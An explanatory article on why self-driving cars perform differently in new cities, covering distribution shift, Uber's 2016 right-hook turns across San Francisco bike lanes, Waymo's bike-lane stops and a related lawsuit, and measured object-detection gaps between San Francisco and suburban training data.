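# Why self-driving cars meet new situations in new cities: cyclists, bike lanes and other local differences

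## What does a self-driving car learn from the cities it was trained in?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake without a person driving. Most people encounter the technology as a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers. A company that develops or runs a fleet of these cars is called an operator. The leading operator in the United States is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with the California Public Utilities Commission in January, reports more than 450,000 driverless trips a week for paying riders in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas.

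Engineers train most of the driving behaviour of these cars from recordings of streets instead of writing it by hand. They label the recordings with the correct answers (this shape is a cyclist, that cyclist turned left two seconds later), then adjust the many numbers in a model, which is a large mathematical function, until its outputs match those answers. The recordings come from particular places, so the numbers come to reflect the patterns of those places, such as the usual kinds of bicycle, the width of the lanes and how early riders move out to pass an obstacle. Some of these patterns hold everywhere and others only locally, but the training procedure does not separate them.

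### One cyclist, from sensor to steering

Waymo (2019) published a video in which its car detected a cyclist in a bike lane, a little ahead and to the right, and predicted that the rider would leave the lane to get around a parked trailer blocking it farther on. In a safety report, Waymo (2020) divided the software that does this work into perception, behaviour prediction and a planner.

Perception is the software that turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their return) into a list of objects with positions, sizes and types. For the cyclist, it also outputs a heading and a speed. The software learns from training data which clusters of pixels and laser points to label "cyclist", so the variety of that data matters. Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) lists tandems, recumbents, tricycles and velomobiles (pedal vehicles with a shell)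 among the machines that the company's software has to recognise. It adds that a cyclist may walk a bike along the sidewalk one moment and ride at 30 miles per hour the next.

A self-driving car gets much of its information about a city's fixed features from a map. Waymo (2020) explained that its staff first drive sensor-equipped cars down each street of a new area. The company then turns the recordings into a three-dimensional map and adds speed limits, lane lines, traffic signals and other features. The car therefore has the position of a bike lane before it arrives. It also compares the map with its live sensor readings, and when a road has changed, it can reroute and send the change to the rest of the fleet. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) described the map as a "prior", one more input beside the sensors.

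Prediction software estimates what other road users will do in the next few seconds. It produces several possible paths for each of them from their speed, direction and type, and from circumstances such as a blocked lane. For the cyclist, one path stops behind the trailer and another swings left into the car's lane. The software bases the probability and timing of the swing largely on what riders did in the recordings. If riders in the training city moved out early, and riders in the new city wait until the last few metres, the software will predict the swing too early. The map is of limited help because it shows lanes and signs, such as a stop sign facing a driver on a side street, but not how local cyclists respond to an obstacle.

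Planning is the software that chooses the car's own path and speed. If a cyclist seems likely to swing out, the planner can slow the car or make room well in advance. Written rules affect this stage most directly. San Francisco, for instance, has Safety Zones where buses and streetcars pick up passengers, and a car passing a stopped bus there may not exceed 10 miles per hour unless signs allow it. Waymo put these zones into its map. Rules about right turns on roads with bike lanes also differ between cities and states, and Waymo builds them into its system, according to Let's Talk Autonomous Driving, a public-information site about driverless cars. Uber's test cars made these turns incorrectly in San Francisco in 2016.

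Waymo no longer uses separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single "foundation model", a large network whose parts can be trained together. One part combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. Another, a vision-language model (one that works with both images and text), handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. Both feed a decoder that predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's own path. The network still produces explicit objects and lanes as intermediate outputs, which engineers can check, and a separate layer tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

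Most of the behaviour of Waymo's cars comes from data rather than handwritten rules. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an outside commentary published by Understanding AI, calls the picture of Waymo as a collection of such rules false or at least greatly exaggerated. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in those recordings. A large share of what the model learns therefore comes from the cities where the fleet already operates.

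### A habit that nobody wrote down

Waymo's *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) gives a small example of local learning. San Franciscans often drive slightly slower up steep streets. Waymo's models learned this from experience in the city, and its cars now do the same, depending on the speed and flow of traffic. The cars also adjust where they wait before a turn, since local drivers prefer different spots at different intersections.

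Waymo published no measurements with these claims, so the size of the effect is unknown. A slow climb does little harm anywhere, but the model can learn other habits in the same way, such as how closely drivers pass cyclists or how readily they pull into a bike lane. Unless the engineers give the model a way to tell cities apart, it will carry these habits to the next city.

Learned behaviour can also conflict with a written rule. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a writer for The Washington Post, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in one week that failed to stop as he was crossing at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler objected that a prediction should not override a law meant to protect him. His count comes from one person in one week,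 so it cannot give a failure rate, but the case shows how a learned prediction can determine whether a car follows a rule that its engineers know.

### Distribution shift

Statisticians have a name for the underlying problem. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Let *x* stand for an input, such as the sensor readings from a street scene, and *y* for the correct answer, such as "a cyclist who is about to move left". The joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each pairing of scene and answer. A new city brings a distribution shift when its joint distribution differs from the one in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) builds its account of the subject on this joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

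*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*)

*P*(*x*) is how often each scene *x* occurs, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is how likely each answer *y* is given scene *x*. Either can change when the car moves to another city.

**Familiar things look different.** Statisticians call it covariate shift when scenes change but the correct answers stay the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons, which it has never seen. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) traces such shifts in driving to changes in lighting and weather. In San Francisco's Balboa Terrace, very heavy fog caused what Waymo (2023) called a temporary issue. The company reported that newer software handled the scenario in testing. Road signs can have the same effect.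 Waymo noted that schools in Arizona place temporary signs in the roadway and schools in California do not. A school zone therefore looks different in the two states, although the driver should take care in both.

**The same scene calls for a different answer.** This is called concept shift, and it means that *P*(*y* | *x*) itself changes. Suppose the law in one city tells a driver to enter the bike lane before turning right, and the law in another tells the driver to stay out of it until the turn. The correct path then differs even if the two intersections are identical. Concept shift can affect prediction as well as planning. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes it for software that controls traffic lights: once the pattern of traffic has changed, the same snapshot of an intersection can be followed by very different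 traffic over the next few minutes. Local customs also cause concept shift. Waymo's *Cities, freeways, airports* lists the "Pittsburgh left" among the challenges of particular places. In this custom, a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green.

More recordings from the training city cannot fix a concept shift, because they only reinforce the behavior the model learned there. The model needs an input that distinguishes the two cities, such as a local rule stored in the map.

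**Familiar things occur in different proportions.** A city can also contain nothing new at all and still be harder. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as sub-population shift and writes it as a change of weights:

Σ α<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *y*) → Σ β<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *y*)

Each *p*<sub>i</sub> describes one kind of situation, with its scenes and their correct answers. The situations are the same in both places, and only their shares change, from α to β. San Francisco's Wiggle, a zigzag bicycle route about a mile long, is a plausible example. Waymo showed its car there with a bike lane on each side and riders ahead in both lanes. Many cities can have such a layout, but a car that works near a popular bicycle route will meet it far more often.

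An example with invented figures shows how much a scenario's share of encounters matters. Suppose a scenario of this kind makes up 0.1% of a car's encounters in city A and 5% in city B, and the software makes errors in 5% of those encounters and 0.01% of all others.

City A: 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00015, or 0.015%

City B: 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0026, or 0.26%

The total error rate rises some 17-fold, although neither the software nor the scenario has changed. For every 100,000 encounters, the counts are as follows:

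| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with the scenario | 100 | 5,000 |
| Errors in those encounters | 5 | 250 |
| All other encounters | 99,900 | 95,000 |
| Errors in all other encounters | about 10 | about 10 |
| Total errors | about 15 | about 260 |

In city A the scenario causes a third of the errors. Halving its error rate would lower the city's total by only about a sixth, so an engineer could reasonably work on something else. In city B the scenario causes 96% of the errors, and the same improvement would remove nearly half of them. A weakness can therefore stay in the software for years while doing little harm in the city where it arose. An "error" here could be a late brake or a wrong label as well as a crash.

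In real cities, these changes occur together. Hundreds of mannequins stand outside the shops of Los Angeles's Fashion District, and Waymo recognised that its software could mistake them for pedestrians about to cross. Human shapes at the kerb are more common there than elsewhere, and many of them should be labelled as mannequins rather than pedestrians. Experiments that train software in one city and test it in another measure the total drop in performance, but do not always separate its causes.

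### The operational design domain

Operators and regulators set the limits of a self-driving system by its operational design domain, the places, times and conditions the operator designed it for. California's definition covers geographic area, road type, speed range and environmental conditions such as weather and daylight, along with other constraints. The domain in Waymo's filing includes every type of road from freeways to driveways, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The software will not plan a route outside the approved area, and if conditions leave the domain during a trip, the car should bring itself to a safe stop.

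On 21 November 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles extended Waymo's area to more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. Apart from the geography, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions the cars may drive in, stayed as the department had approved it in March. It lists the same roads, speeds, weather and hours for Sacramento as for San Francisco. It does not cover the number of cyclists, how people ride, or where drivers wait before a turn. An operational design domain can exclude only conditions that somebody has thought to list. A car can detect widespread snow and stop, but a local habit that differs slightly from the training data is much harder to detect.

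Waymo told the commission that its technology had proved "highly transferable" to new environments, but that it still completes a validation process in each new area before removing the driver. California also requires its own testing, under rules that date from 28 April 2026 (Insurance Journal, *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs*, 2026). Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer of an ordinary self-driving car must complete at least 50,000 autonomous test miles across the intended domain before applying for a first permit, and 25,000 to amend the domain later. It must also submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and name the common conditions in which its cars cannot drive reliably.

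The manufacturer can name only the conditions it knows about, and the required mileage may not be enough to reveal the others. Suppose a car meets some local situation once in every 1,000 miles and handles it wrongly 5% of the time. In 25,000 miles it will meet the situation about 25 times, and the chance that it makes no errors is 0.95<sup>25</sup>, or about 28%. If the situation arises only once in 10,000 miles, that chance rises to nearly 90%. If the car made no errors, the permit would cover the area and the operator would have no sign of the weakness.

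## What has gone wrong in San Francisco's bike lanes?

Self-driving cars have drawn two sets of complaints about how they behave around San Francisco's bike lanes. In December 2016, test cars from the ride-hailing company Uber turned right across the lanes in a way that California law forbids. Uber admitted a fault in its software. In 2025 and 2026, cyclists complained that Waymo's robotaxis were stopping in the lanes to pick up and drop off passengers. This is harder to classify as a fault, because the company may have intended the cars to do it.

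### Uber's test in December 2016

Uber brought its self-driving cars to San Francisco after first testing them in Pittsburgh. San Francisco had more than 200 miles of bike lanes, according to The Drive's *Uber Says Its Self-Driving Cars Have a “Problem” With Bike Lanes*. On Monday 12 December, two days before the launch, Uber gave a demonstration ride to Brian Wiedenmeier, head of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, a cycling advocacy group. In the coalition's *A Warning to People Who Bike*, he reported that his car, which was in self-driving mode, and the Uber ahead of it twice made an unsafe "right-hook-style turn through a bike lane".

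Wiedenmeier told Uber's policy and engineering staff about the danger, and they said they would work on it. Uber launched on the Wednesday anyway. The company already had reason to know about this kind of turn, because the coalition had advised it that autumn on safety videos for professional drivers, which covered right hooks.

On launch day Uber told Wiedenmeier that it had given its safety drivers a new instruction, Business Insider reported. These trained drivers, who sat at the wheel and could take over, were to switch off self-driving mode when approaching a right turn on a street with a bike lane. Uber could keep carrying passengers while its engineers looked for a fix, but the drivers had to remember the instruction at every such turn.

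An Uber spokeswoman then confirmed the problem to The Guardian. Uber blamed its programming, not human error, according to Engadget's *Uber admits its self-driving cars have trouble with bike lanes* (2016).

A dispute over permits ended the test. *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Could Be a Threat to Bicyclists* (Korosec, 2016) reported that the California Department of Motor Vehicles had ordered Uber to stop until it obtained a testing permit, which twenty other companies already held. Uber refused, arguing that the rules did not apply because its cars still needed a person to actively control and monitor them. According to *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights* (Morris, 2017), the department revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber withdrew the cars about a week after the launch.

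### How a right hook happens

In a right-hook turn, a car turns right across the path of a cyclist who is going straight. The danger comes from the street layout, because a bike lane usually runs along the right-hand edge and puts the cyclist to the right of the turning car.

An example with invented figures shows how little time a cyclist and a car turning across the bike lane have to avoid a collision. The two are level 20 metres before a corner. The car slows steadily from 20 to 10 miles per hour, and the cyclist holds 12. The car reaches the corner after 3 seconds, with the cyclist 4 metres behind it. The cyclist covers those 4 metres in about three-quarters of a second, but a car 5 metres long, moving at 10 miles per hour, needs about 1.6 seconds to clear a lane 2 metres wide. Unless one of them brakes or swerves, the bicycle hits the side of the car.

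Human drivers make the same mistake. Many believe they are never allowed to enter a bike lane, so they stay out of it until the corner and then cut across, according to the City of Menlo Park's *Turn from the curb, how to avoid right hook collisions* (2023). Menlo Park ranks the resulting collisions among the deadliest kinds of crash.

California deals with the problem by requiring a driver whose turn crosses an adjacent bike lane to move into the lane before turning, under section 21717 of its vehicle code (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*). Section 21209 allows this only within 200 feet (61 metres) of the intersection (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 21209*). At 20 miles per hour, that gives the driver just under seven seconds to check for cyclists, find a gap and move over. A cyclist who comes up from behind can then wait behind the car or pass it on the left, so the car no longer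 has a cyclist on its right when it turns.

### The same turn in Oregon

Oregon has the opposite rule. Drivers there may cross a bike lane while turning but may not move into it to prepare for the turn, according to the Oregon DMV's *Oregon Traffic Law Basics*. They must also yield to anyone riding in the lane before crossing it. Turning cars therefore stay out of the bike lane until the corner, where the cyclist's safety depends on the driver yielding.

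| | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Car's position before a right turn | In the bike lane, within 200 feet of the intersection | Outside the bike lane until the turn itself |
| Where car and cyclist are most likely to conflict | Along the approach, as the car merges | At the corner, as the car crosses |
| Driver's main task | Find a gap between cyclists and merge | Look back along the lane and yield |

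Uber's cars turned right across the bike lane without first merging into it, which is roughly what Oregon requires. In Portland, this would be legal as long as the car yielded to every cyclist in the lane. In San Francisco, it is illegal even when the lane is empty, because California requires drivers to merge whether or not a cyclist is there. A car that had learned to merge in California would break Oregon's law if it did the same before a right turn in Portland.

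This is a case of concept shift, and it also changes what the software should expect of other drivers. If a car ahead drifts into the bike lane 150 feet before a corner in San Francisco, it is probably about to turn right. The same movement in Portland is weaker evidence of a turn, because a law-abiding driver there would not enter the bike lane to prepare for one. A company that moves from one state to the other has to change how its own car turns and what it expects of other drivers. It can write the turn into the software as a local rule, but the right expectations depend on how closely local drivers follow the law.

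### Did training in Pittsburgh cause the fault?

Uber's software may have learned how to make right turns in Pittsburgh and then made them the same way in San Francisco, where that was wrong. The order of events suggests this explanation, but none of the accounts of the test gives evidence for it. Korosec mentions the Pittsburgh tests and explains California's rule, but does not link the two. Neither she nor The Drive compares California's rule with Pennsylvania's, and the explanation works only if the two places differ in law or local habit.

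"A programming problem" could mean that Uber's engineers never wrote the merge into the software. In that case the cars would have made the same turn beside a bike lane in Pittsburgh, and San Francisco only gave the coalition's director more chances to see it. The engineers might instead have told the planner to keep out of bike lanes at all times, a misunderstanding that Menlo Park describes in human drivers. Or the map might have left out the lane, so that the software treated the corner as an ordinary one. The turn would count as a failure to adapt to a new city only if it was correct in Pittsburgh and incorrect in San Francisco.

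HotHardware's *Cyclists Beware* weakly suggests that the fault was general, since it warned cyclists in both San Francisco and Pittsburgh about Uber's cars. Korosec noted that both fleets used the same Volvo model. However, HotHardware gave no example of a bad turn in Pittsburgh, and it wrongly called the flaw the cars' "number one cause of collision". Wiedenmeier had written that right hooks in general are a primary cause of serious collisions between cars and cyclists, and he reported no collision on his ride.

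The cars also ran red lights during the test, apparently for a different reason. Uber first blamed human error and suspended the person monitoring one of the cars. Morris relayed a New York Times report, based on two anonymous employees and internal documents, that the cars' mapping programs had missed at least six red lights. This is a reason to be careful with Uber's early explanations. But Uber blamed its own software for the bike-lane problem from the start, and it had little to gain by doing so falsely.

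To test directly whether experience in Pittsburgh made the car worse in San Francisco, researchers would need to run the December 2016 software at similar corners in both cities, with a bike lane on the right and no cyclist present. Without that comparison, the episode shows only that a self-driving car can break a local rule its operator could easily have looked up.

### Waymo's stops in bike lanes

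The complaints about Waymo concern where its cars stop. Mission Local's *How did Waymo get onto Market Street* (April 2025) quoted Arvin, a local observer who had recently seen more of the company's cars stopped in crosswalks and bike lanes. Some were waiting in the bike lane for a passenger. Arvin suspected that Waymo was adjusting the cars to be "less safe in a lot of ways", but had no inside knowledge of the software.

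A Reddit video that drew wider attention in June 2026 showed a Waymo with its lights flashing in a green bike lane near Oracle Park, the city's baseball stadium. A cyclist and someone on an electric scooter steered around it, and drivers changed lanes to avoid it, according to World Journal's *自駕計程車Waymo頻頻停靠自行車道 舊金山將開罰*, a Chinese-language article that relays reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle. Matthew Raifman, a transport safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, photographed another Waymo edging into the bike lane near the Ferry Building. He said it lingered there after letting out a passenger, according to Hoodline's *Waymo Robotaxis Turn San Francisco Bike Lanes Into Drop-Off Zones* (2026).

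Photographs and videos show that self-driving cars stop in bike lanes, but not how often, because people don't usually photograph the cars that stop elsewhere. A picture also may not show whether a person was driving. After a Waymo was found in a bike lane in Denver, where the company was still testing with people at the wheel, Waymo said the human driver had parked it there, according to BGR's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Blocks A Bike Lane*.

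Section 21209 of the California Vehicle Code lets a driver enter a bike lane only to park where parking is permitted, to enter or leave the roadway, or to prepare for a turn within 200 feet of an intersection. World Journal lists further exceptions to the ban on stopping in bike lanes, for towing, rubbish collection, newspaper delivery, utility work and emergencies. Ordinary taxi drop-offs are not among the exceptions. The city's transport agency wants robotaxis and other ride-hailing cars to use loading zones.

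Human drivers often break the same rule. The city issued 1,000 tickets for stopping in bike lanes during a crackdown in March 2025, but fewer than 300 a month in the second half of that year, after it had eased enforcement. Ticket counts depend heavily on how hard officers look, so we can't tell from them whether a Waymo is more or less likely than a human driver to block a lane.

### The lawsuit over an opened door

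The most serious allegation comes from Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist who sued Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, on 6 June 2025. In *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages*, her lawyers, Stephenson and Noosha (2025), describe a collision on 16 February that year. Hanki was riding in a marked bike lane on 7th Street, just south of Market Street, shortly after noon. A driverless Waymo with four passengers had pulled over to the kerb beside the lane. A sign there banned stopping at all times, except by six-wheeled commercial vehicles for up to 30 minutes.

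A back-seat passenger opened the car's left-hand door into Hanki's path. At the same moment, according to her lawyers, a second driverless Waymo had crossed into the bike lane from the other side as it moved towards the kerb to drop off passengers. Hanki hit the open door, flew sideways off her bicycle and struck the second car. An ambulance took her for emergency treatment. *Incident 1537*, an entry in the public AI Incident Database, lists brain, spinal and soft-tissue injuries among her claims.

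Press accounts changed where the first Waymo had stopped. road.cc, a cycling news site, reported that it was in the bike lane, but Stephenson and Noosha place it beside the lane, at a kerb where it was not allowed to stop. The difference matters because keeping the car out of the bike lane would not have prevented the collision they describe. To prevent it, the car would have had to stop somewhere else, or the passenger would have had to wait before opening the door.

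To address that second problem, Waymo's cars warn passengers when a cyclist is approaching and show cyclists a visual signal when a door may be about to open, according to Waymo's *Advocacy Meets Innovation*. Hanki's lawyers call this feature "Safe Exit" and allege that it did not alert the passenger. They suggest that it malfunctioned, failed to engage or had a design flaw. The car's records could help distinguish between these possibilities, because they might show whether the software detected Hanki and then issued a warning.

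The suit makes four claims: intentional battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress, negligence and strict product liability. For battery, Stephenson and Noosha argue that Waymo knew to a "substantial certainty" that its drop-offs would injure cyclists. They also allege that it kept its practices for profit, because changing them would have made the service less efficient. The negligence claim does not require such knowledge, only that Waymo failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Whether Waymo made a mistake or a choice still matters for punitive damages, which the lawyers seek for conscious disregard of cyclists' safety.

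For passengers getting out into bike lanes, the lawyers rely partly on section 21211 of the vehicle code, which looks like one of their weaker arguments. In Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), that section covers "class I" bikeways, which are separate from the road, and other bicycle paths and trails. Waymo could argue that a marked lane on 7th Street is neither. The lawyers also cite California's rule against opening a door into traffic, which fits the alleged events more closely.

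In an article labeled as AI-assisted, Hoodline reported in June 2026 that the case was still active in San Francisco Superior Court. The account of the collision and the claims about Waymo's motives remain allegations.

### Did Waymo's cars lack knowledge, or did Waymo make a choice?

Christopher White, a later executive director of the coalition, says that when advocates asked Waymo about the stops, the company told them that respecting bike lanes was "too high a bar" because customers expect to be dropped off there. White made the claim in Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox*, and added that the companies call such stops normal practice. If his account is accurate, the stops are deliberate policy.

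White is describing a private conversation, and he leads a group that opposes the practice. Waymo did not respond when Futurism asked about his account. In a statement to the Chronicle, relayed by Hoodline and World Journal, Waymo neither confirmed nor denied his account. It called picking up and dropping off passengers "a complex challenge" and said it was looking into how its cars had done so near Oracle Park. It also supported more loading zones on busy streets and better protection for bike lanes.

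Distribution shift is a poor explanation for Waymo's stops in San Francisco's bike lanes. The company had published footage of its cars driving beside cyclists there in 2021, so the city was not new to it in 2025. Its maps are also designed to include lane lines. A car that can follow a bike lane for a mile should not mistake it for a parking space at the end of the trip. The software might have misread the complicated sign on 7th Street, or the map might have lacked it. Either error could explain one bad stop, but not repeated stops in lanes painted bright green.

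Where a car stops also depends on what the company wants from its service. In a comment to the county's transport authority, Waymo (2024) described a warning for pick-ups and drop-offs that involve a long walk, and a setting that lets passengers minimise walking. It presented both as accessibility features developed with advocates. A stop at the door can matter a great deal to a passenger who is blind or has difficulty walking, but it may put the car in a bike lane if one runs along the kerb.

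A simplified calculation shows where the choice enters. Suppose that the software gives each possible stopping place a cost and picks the lowest:

cost = walking distance in metres + *P* (if the car would block a bike lane)

Suppose a car can stop in a bike lane at the passenger's door or in an empty loading zone 120 metres away. The software scores each option by its distance from the passenger in metres, adds a penalty, *P*, for stopping in a bike lane, and picks the lower score. The company sets *P*. The loading zone scores 120. If *P* is 50, the bike lane scores 50 and the car stops there. If *P* is 200, the bike lane scores 200 and the car goes to the loading zone. The software recognises the lane equally well and measures the same distance in both cases. Waymo has not published how its cars choose where to stop, so these figures illustrate only the general problem.

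More data could improve the car's estimate of whether a loading zone will be free or how soon the next cyclist will arrive. But *P* is how many metres the company will ask a passenger to walk to keep a bike lane clear, and street recordings can't establish the right value for that. Engineers could try to learn it from human drivers, but many of those drivers stop in bike lanes too. The cars would learn to do the same, and more recordings would make them do it more consistently. Learning from passengers' ratings would have a similar flaw, because the cyclists who have to swerve around the car don't rate the trip.

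Waymo's cars may treat the laws on stopping and parking as one consideration among several. Stephenson and Noosha quote a safety plan that the company sent to the California Public Utilities Commission in March 2025, which describes a car that "factors in compliance" with those laws. That wording hints at such a system, but it could also be loose drafting. The lawyers call it misleading because, in their view, the cars routinely stop in prohibited places.

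An operator can also give the car a fixed list of stopping places, so that it doesn't choose where to stop. San Francisco did something similar on Market Street, where most private cars may not drive. According to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Announces Next Phase of Waymo Operations on Market Street*, from 26 August 2025 Waymo and a limited number of commercial cars could pick up and drop off passengers there at up to seven set locations during set hours. This shows that a robotaxi service can work with fixed stops on at least one busy street. Using fixed stops across the whole city would mean longer walks for passengers and more demand for loading zones, some of which would already be full.

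There is a reasonable case for sometimes letting self-driving cars stop in bike lanes. If every nearby loading zone is occupied, a car that stays out of the bike lane may have to stop in a traffic lane, which can put the passenger among moving cars, or keep circling, which adds traffic. Some people who saw the Oracle Park video defended the stop as a normal part of city driving. They were arguing about which inconvenience or risk is acceptable, and they accepted that the car had correctly identified its location.

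The evidence therefore suggests that the repeated stops result mainly from a choice about service, though errors may explain some individual cases. White's account is the most direct evidence for this, but Waymo has not confirmed it. Internal records could settle the question by showing whether the software classified a stopping place as a bike lane and selected it anyway. Hanki's lawyers may be able to obtain such records for the two cars on 7th Street.

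From 1 July 2026, police officers in California can issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the operator when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, including by stopping illegally. Hoodline reports that an officer can hand the notice to a company representative at the scene or send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. In the simplified calculation, regular notices would give Waymo a reason to raise *P*, even if its cars learned nothing new about bike lanes.

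## How much worse does object detection get in a city outside the training data?

Researchers have measured how much accuracy self-driving systems lose in a new city when doing object detection, the part of perception that finds road users and puts a box around each one. They train one detector on recordings from the test city and another on recordings from elsewhere, then test both on the same streets. The difference between the two scores is the domain gap.

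The best-controlled of these experiments used Waymo's recordings from San Francisco and from two places that are more suburban. For vehicles, detection scores were about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale when the system was trained in one setting and tested in the other. For pedestrians, the drop was 18 points in one direction and less than 1 in the other, but a shortage of examples could explain much of the 18-point drop.

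### How researchers score a detector

A 3D detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, length, width, height, heading, object type and confidence score. Researchers compare each box with the one a human labeller drew around the same object. They measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

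In the Waymo experiment, a detection counted as correct if its IoU was at least 0.7 for a vehicle or 0.5 for a pedestrian. The vehicle threshold is strict. Even if the detector gets the size and heading of a 4.7-metre-long car exactly right, the detection fails once the box is about 83 centimetres too far forward. If the car is 2.1 metres wide, a sideways error of 37 centimetres is enough.

Two further quantities describe the whole list of boxes. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence needed to keep a box usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision (AP) combines the two over all confidence levels, where *p*(*r*) is the precision at recall *r*:

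AP = 100 × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> max{*p*(*r*′) : *r*′ ≥ *r*} d*r*

AP ignores which way an object faces, although prediction software needs to know this. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, therefore introduced APH, which weights each correct box by the accuracy of its heading. A perfect heading has a weight of 1, an error of 90 degrees has a weight of 0.5, and a box that faces backwards has a weight of 0. (The formula printed in the paper gives the size of the error, so the weight has to be one minus that.)

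Suppose a street has ten pedestrians. At a high confidence level, the detector outputs five boxes, all correct, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%. At a lower level, it outputs ten boxes, eight of them correct, so precision and recall are both 80%. It never finds the other two pedestrians. Its AP is 100 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 74. If every heading is wrong by 45 degrees, each correct box has a weight of 0.75 and the APH is 55.5.

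### San Francisco against the suburbs

Sun and colleagues at Waymo and Google introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each. Waymo's cars recorded them in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View with the same set of five lidars and five cameras. For the comparison, the researchers combined Phoenix and Mountain View into one suburban group, which gave them 409 training scenes from San Francisco and 389 from the suburbs.

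All the detectors used the same design, PointPillars. It divides the area around the car into a grid of squares, here 33 centimetres wide, and turns the lidar points above each square into one cell of an overhead picture. A neural network then finds the objects in that picture. The researchers trained separate versions on data from San Francisco, from the suburbs and from both, and tested each version in both places. They reported results only for vehicles and pedestrians.

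| APH when tested on | Trained on both | Trained in the same place | Trained in the other place | Domain gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco vehicles | 50.3 | 49.2 | 42.5 | 6.7 |
| San Francisco pedestrians | 46.0 | 47.6 | 29.7 | 17.9 |
| Suburban vehicles | 45.3 | 44.0 | 36.7 | 7.3 |
| Suburban pedestrians | 25.7 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 0.7 |

The domain gaps are differences between the scores in the paper's table. The text of the May 2020 version gives larger gaps of 7.6 points for San Francisco vehicles, 8.0 for suburban vehicles and 19.8 for San Francisco pedestrians. Sun and colleagues do not explain the mismatch, but both sets of figures support the same broad conclusion.

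Only scores from the same row are comparable, because some streets are harder than others. On San Francisco pedestrians, the suburban detector scored 29.7, while a detector trained in San Francisco scored 47.6. The suburban detector scored 20.6 on suburban pedestrians, but that score is from a different row, so it doesn't show that the detector worked better in San Francisco.

### A different place or fewer examples?

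The two training sets had similar numbers of scenes, but the suburban set contained 210,000 pedestrian labels and the San Francisco set contained 2.0 million. A label marks one object in one frame, so the same person accounts for many labels. The suburban detector may have done badly in San Francisco because the pedestrians there were different, or because it had learned from about a tenth as many examples.

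Another experiment in the same paper helps separate these explanations. Sun and colleagues trained PointPillars on random portions of the full training set, which changed the amount of data but not the mixture of places. Pedestrian APH fell from 43.0 with all the data to 27.7 with a tenth of it, a loss of 15.3 points. A random tenth holds roughly 220,000 pedestrian labels, about as many as the suburban set, so a shortage of labels could account for most of the 17.9-point gap in San Francisco.

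The match is imperfect because a random tenth contains only about 80 scenes, which have less variety than the 389 suburban ones. The researchers also tested the detector trained on that tenth in all three cities instead of San Francisco alone. A cleaner experiment would cut San Francisco's pedestrian labels to 210,000, keep the number of scenes the same, and compare the two detectors in San Francisco.

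The vehicle scores are better evidence that place matters. The San Francisco set had 2.9 million vehicle labels and the suburban set had 1.9 million, yet the detector trained on San Francisco scored 7.3 points lower in the suburbs than the detector trained there. A shortage of labels cannot explain that gap. It could explain part of the 6.7-point gap in San Francisco, where the suburban detector scored lower after training on fewer examples.

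In the suburbs, the detector trained in San Francisco did nearly as well on pedestrians as the one trained locally. It had ten times as many labels, which may have masked the effect of the unfamiliar setting. A detector trained on data from both places scored 25.7, 5.1 points higher than one trained on local data alone.

Adding the suburban recordings to the training data lowered the San Francisco pedestrian score from 47.6 to 46.0, although it raised the vehicle score. Fitting the suburban scenes may have made the detector less accurate on crowded streets. The drop could also be chance, since the paper gives a single score for each combination and no range from repeated training.

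### Train in Germany, test in the United States

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, found a much larger gap between countries. They compared five public datasets, including Waymo's and KITTI, an older dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, in clear daytime weather. Their main detector was PointRCNN, which works directly on lidar points. They measured its AP on cars alone, with an IoU threshold of 0.7.

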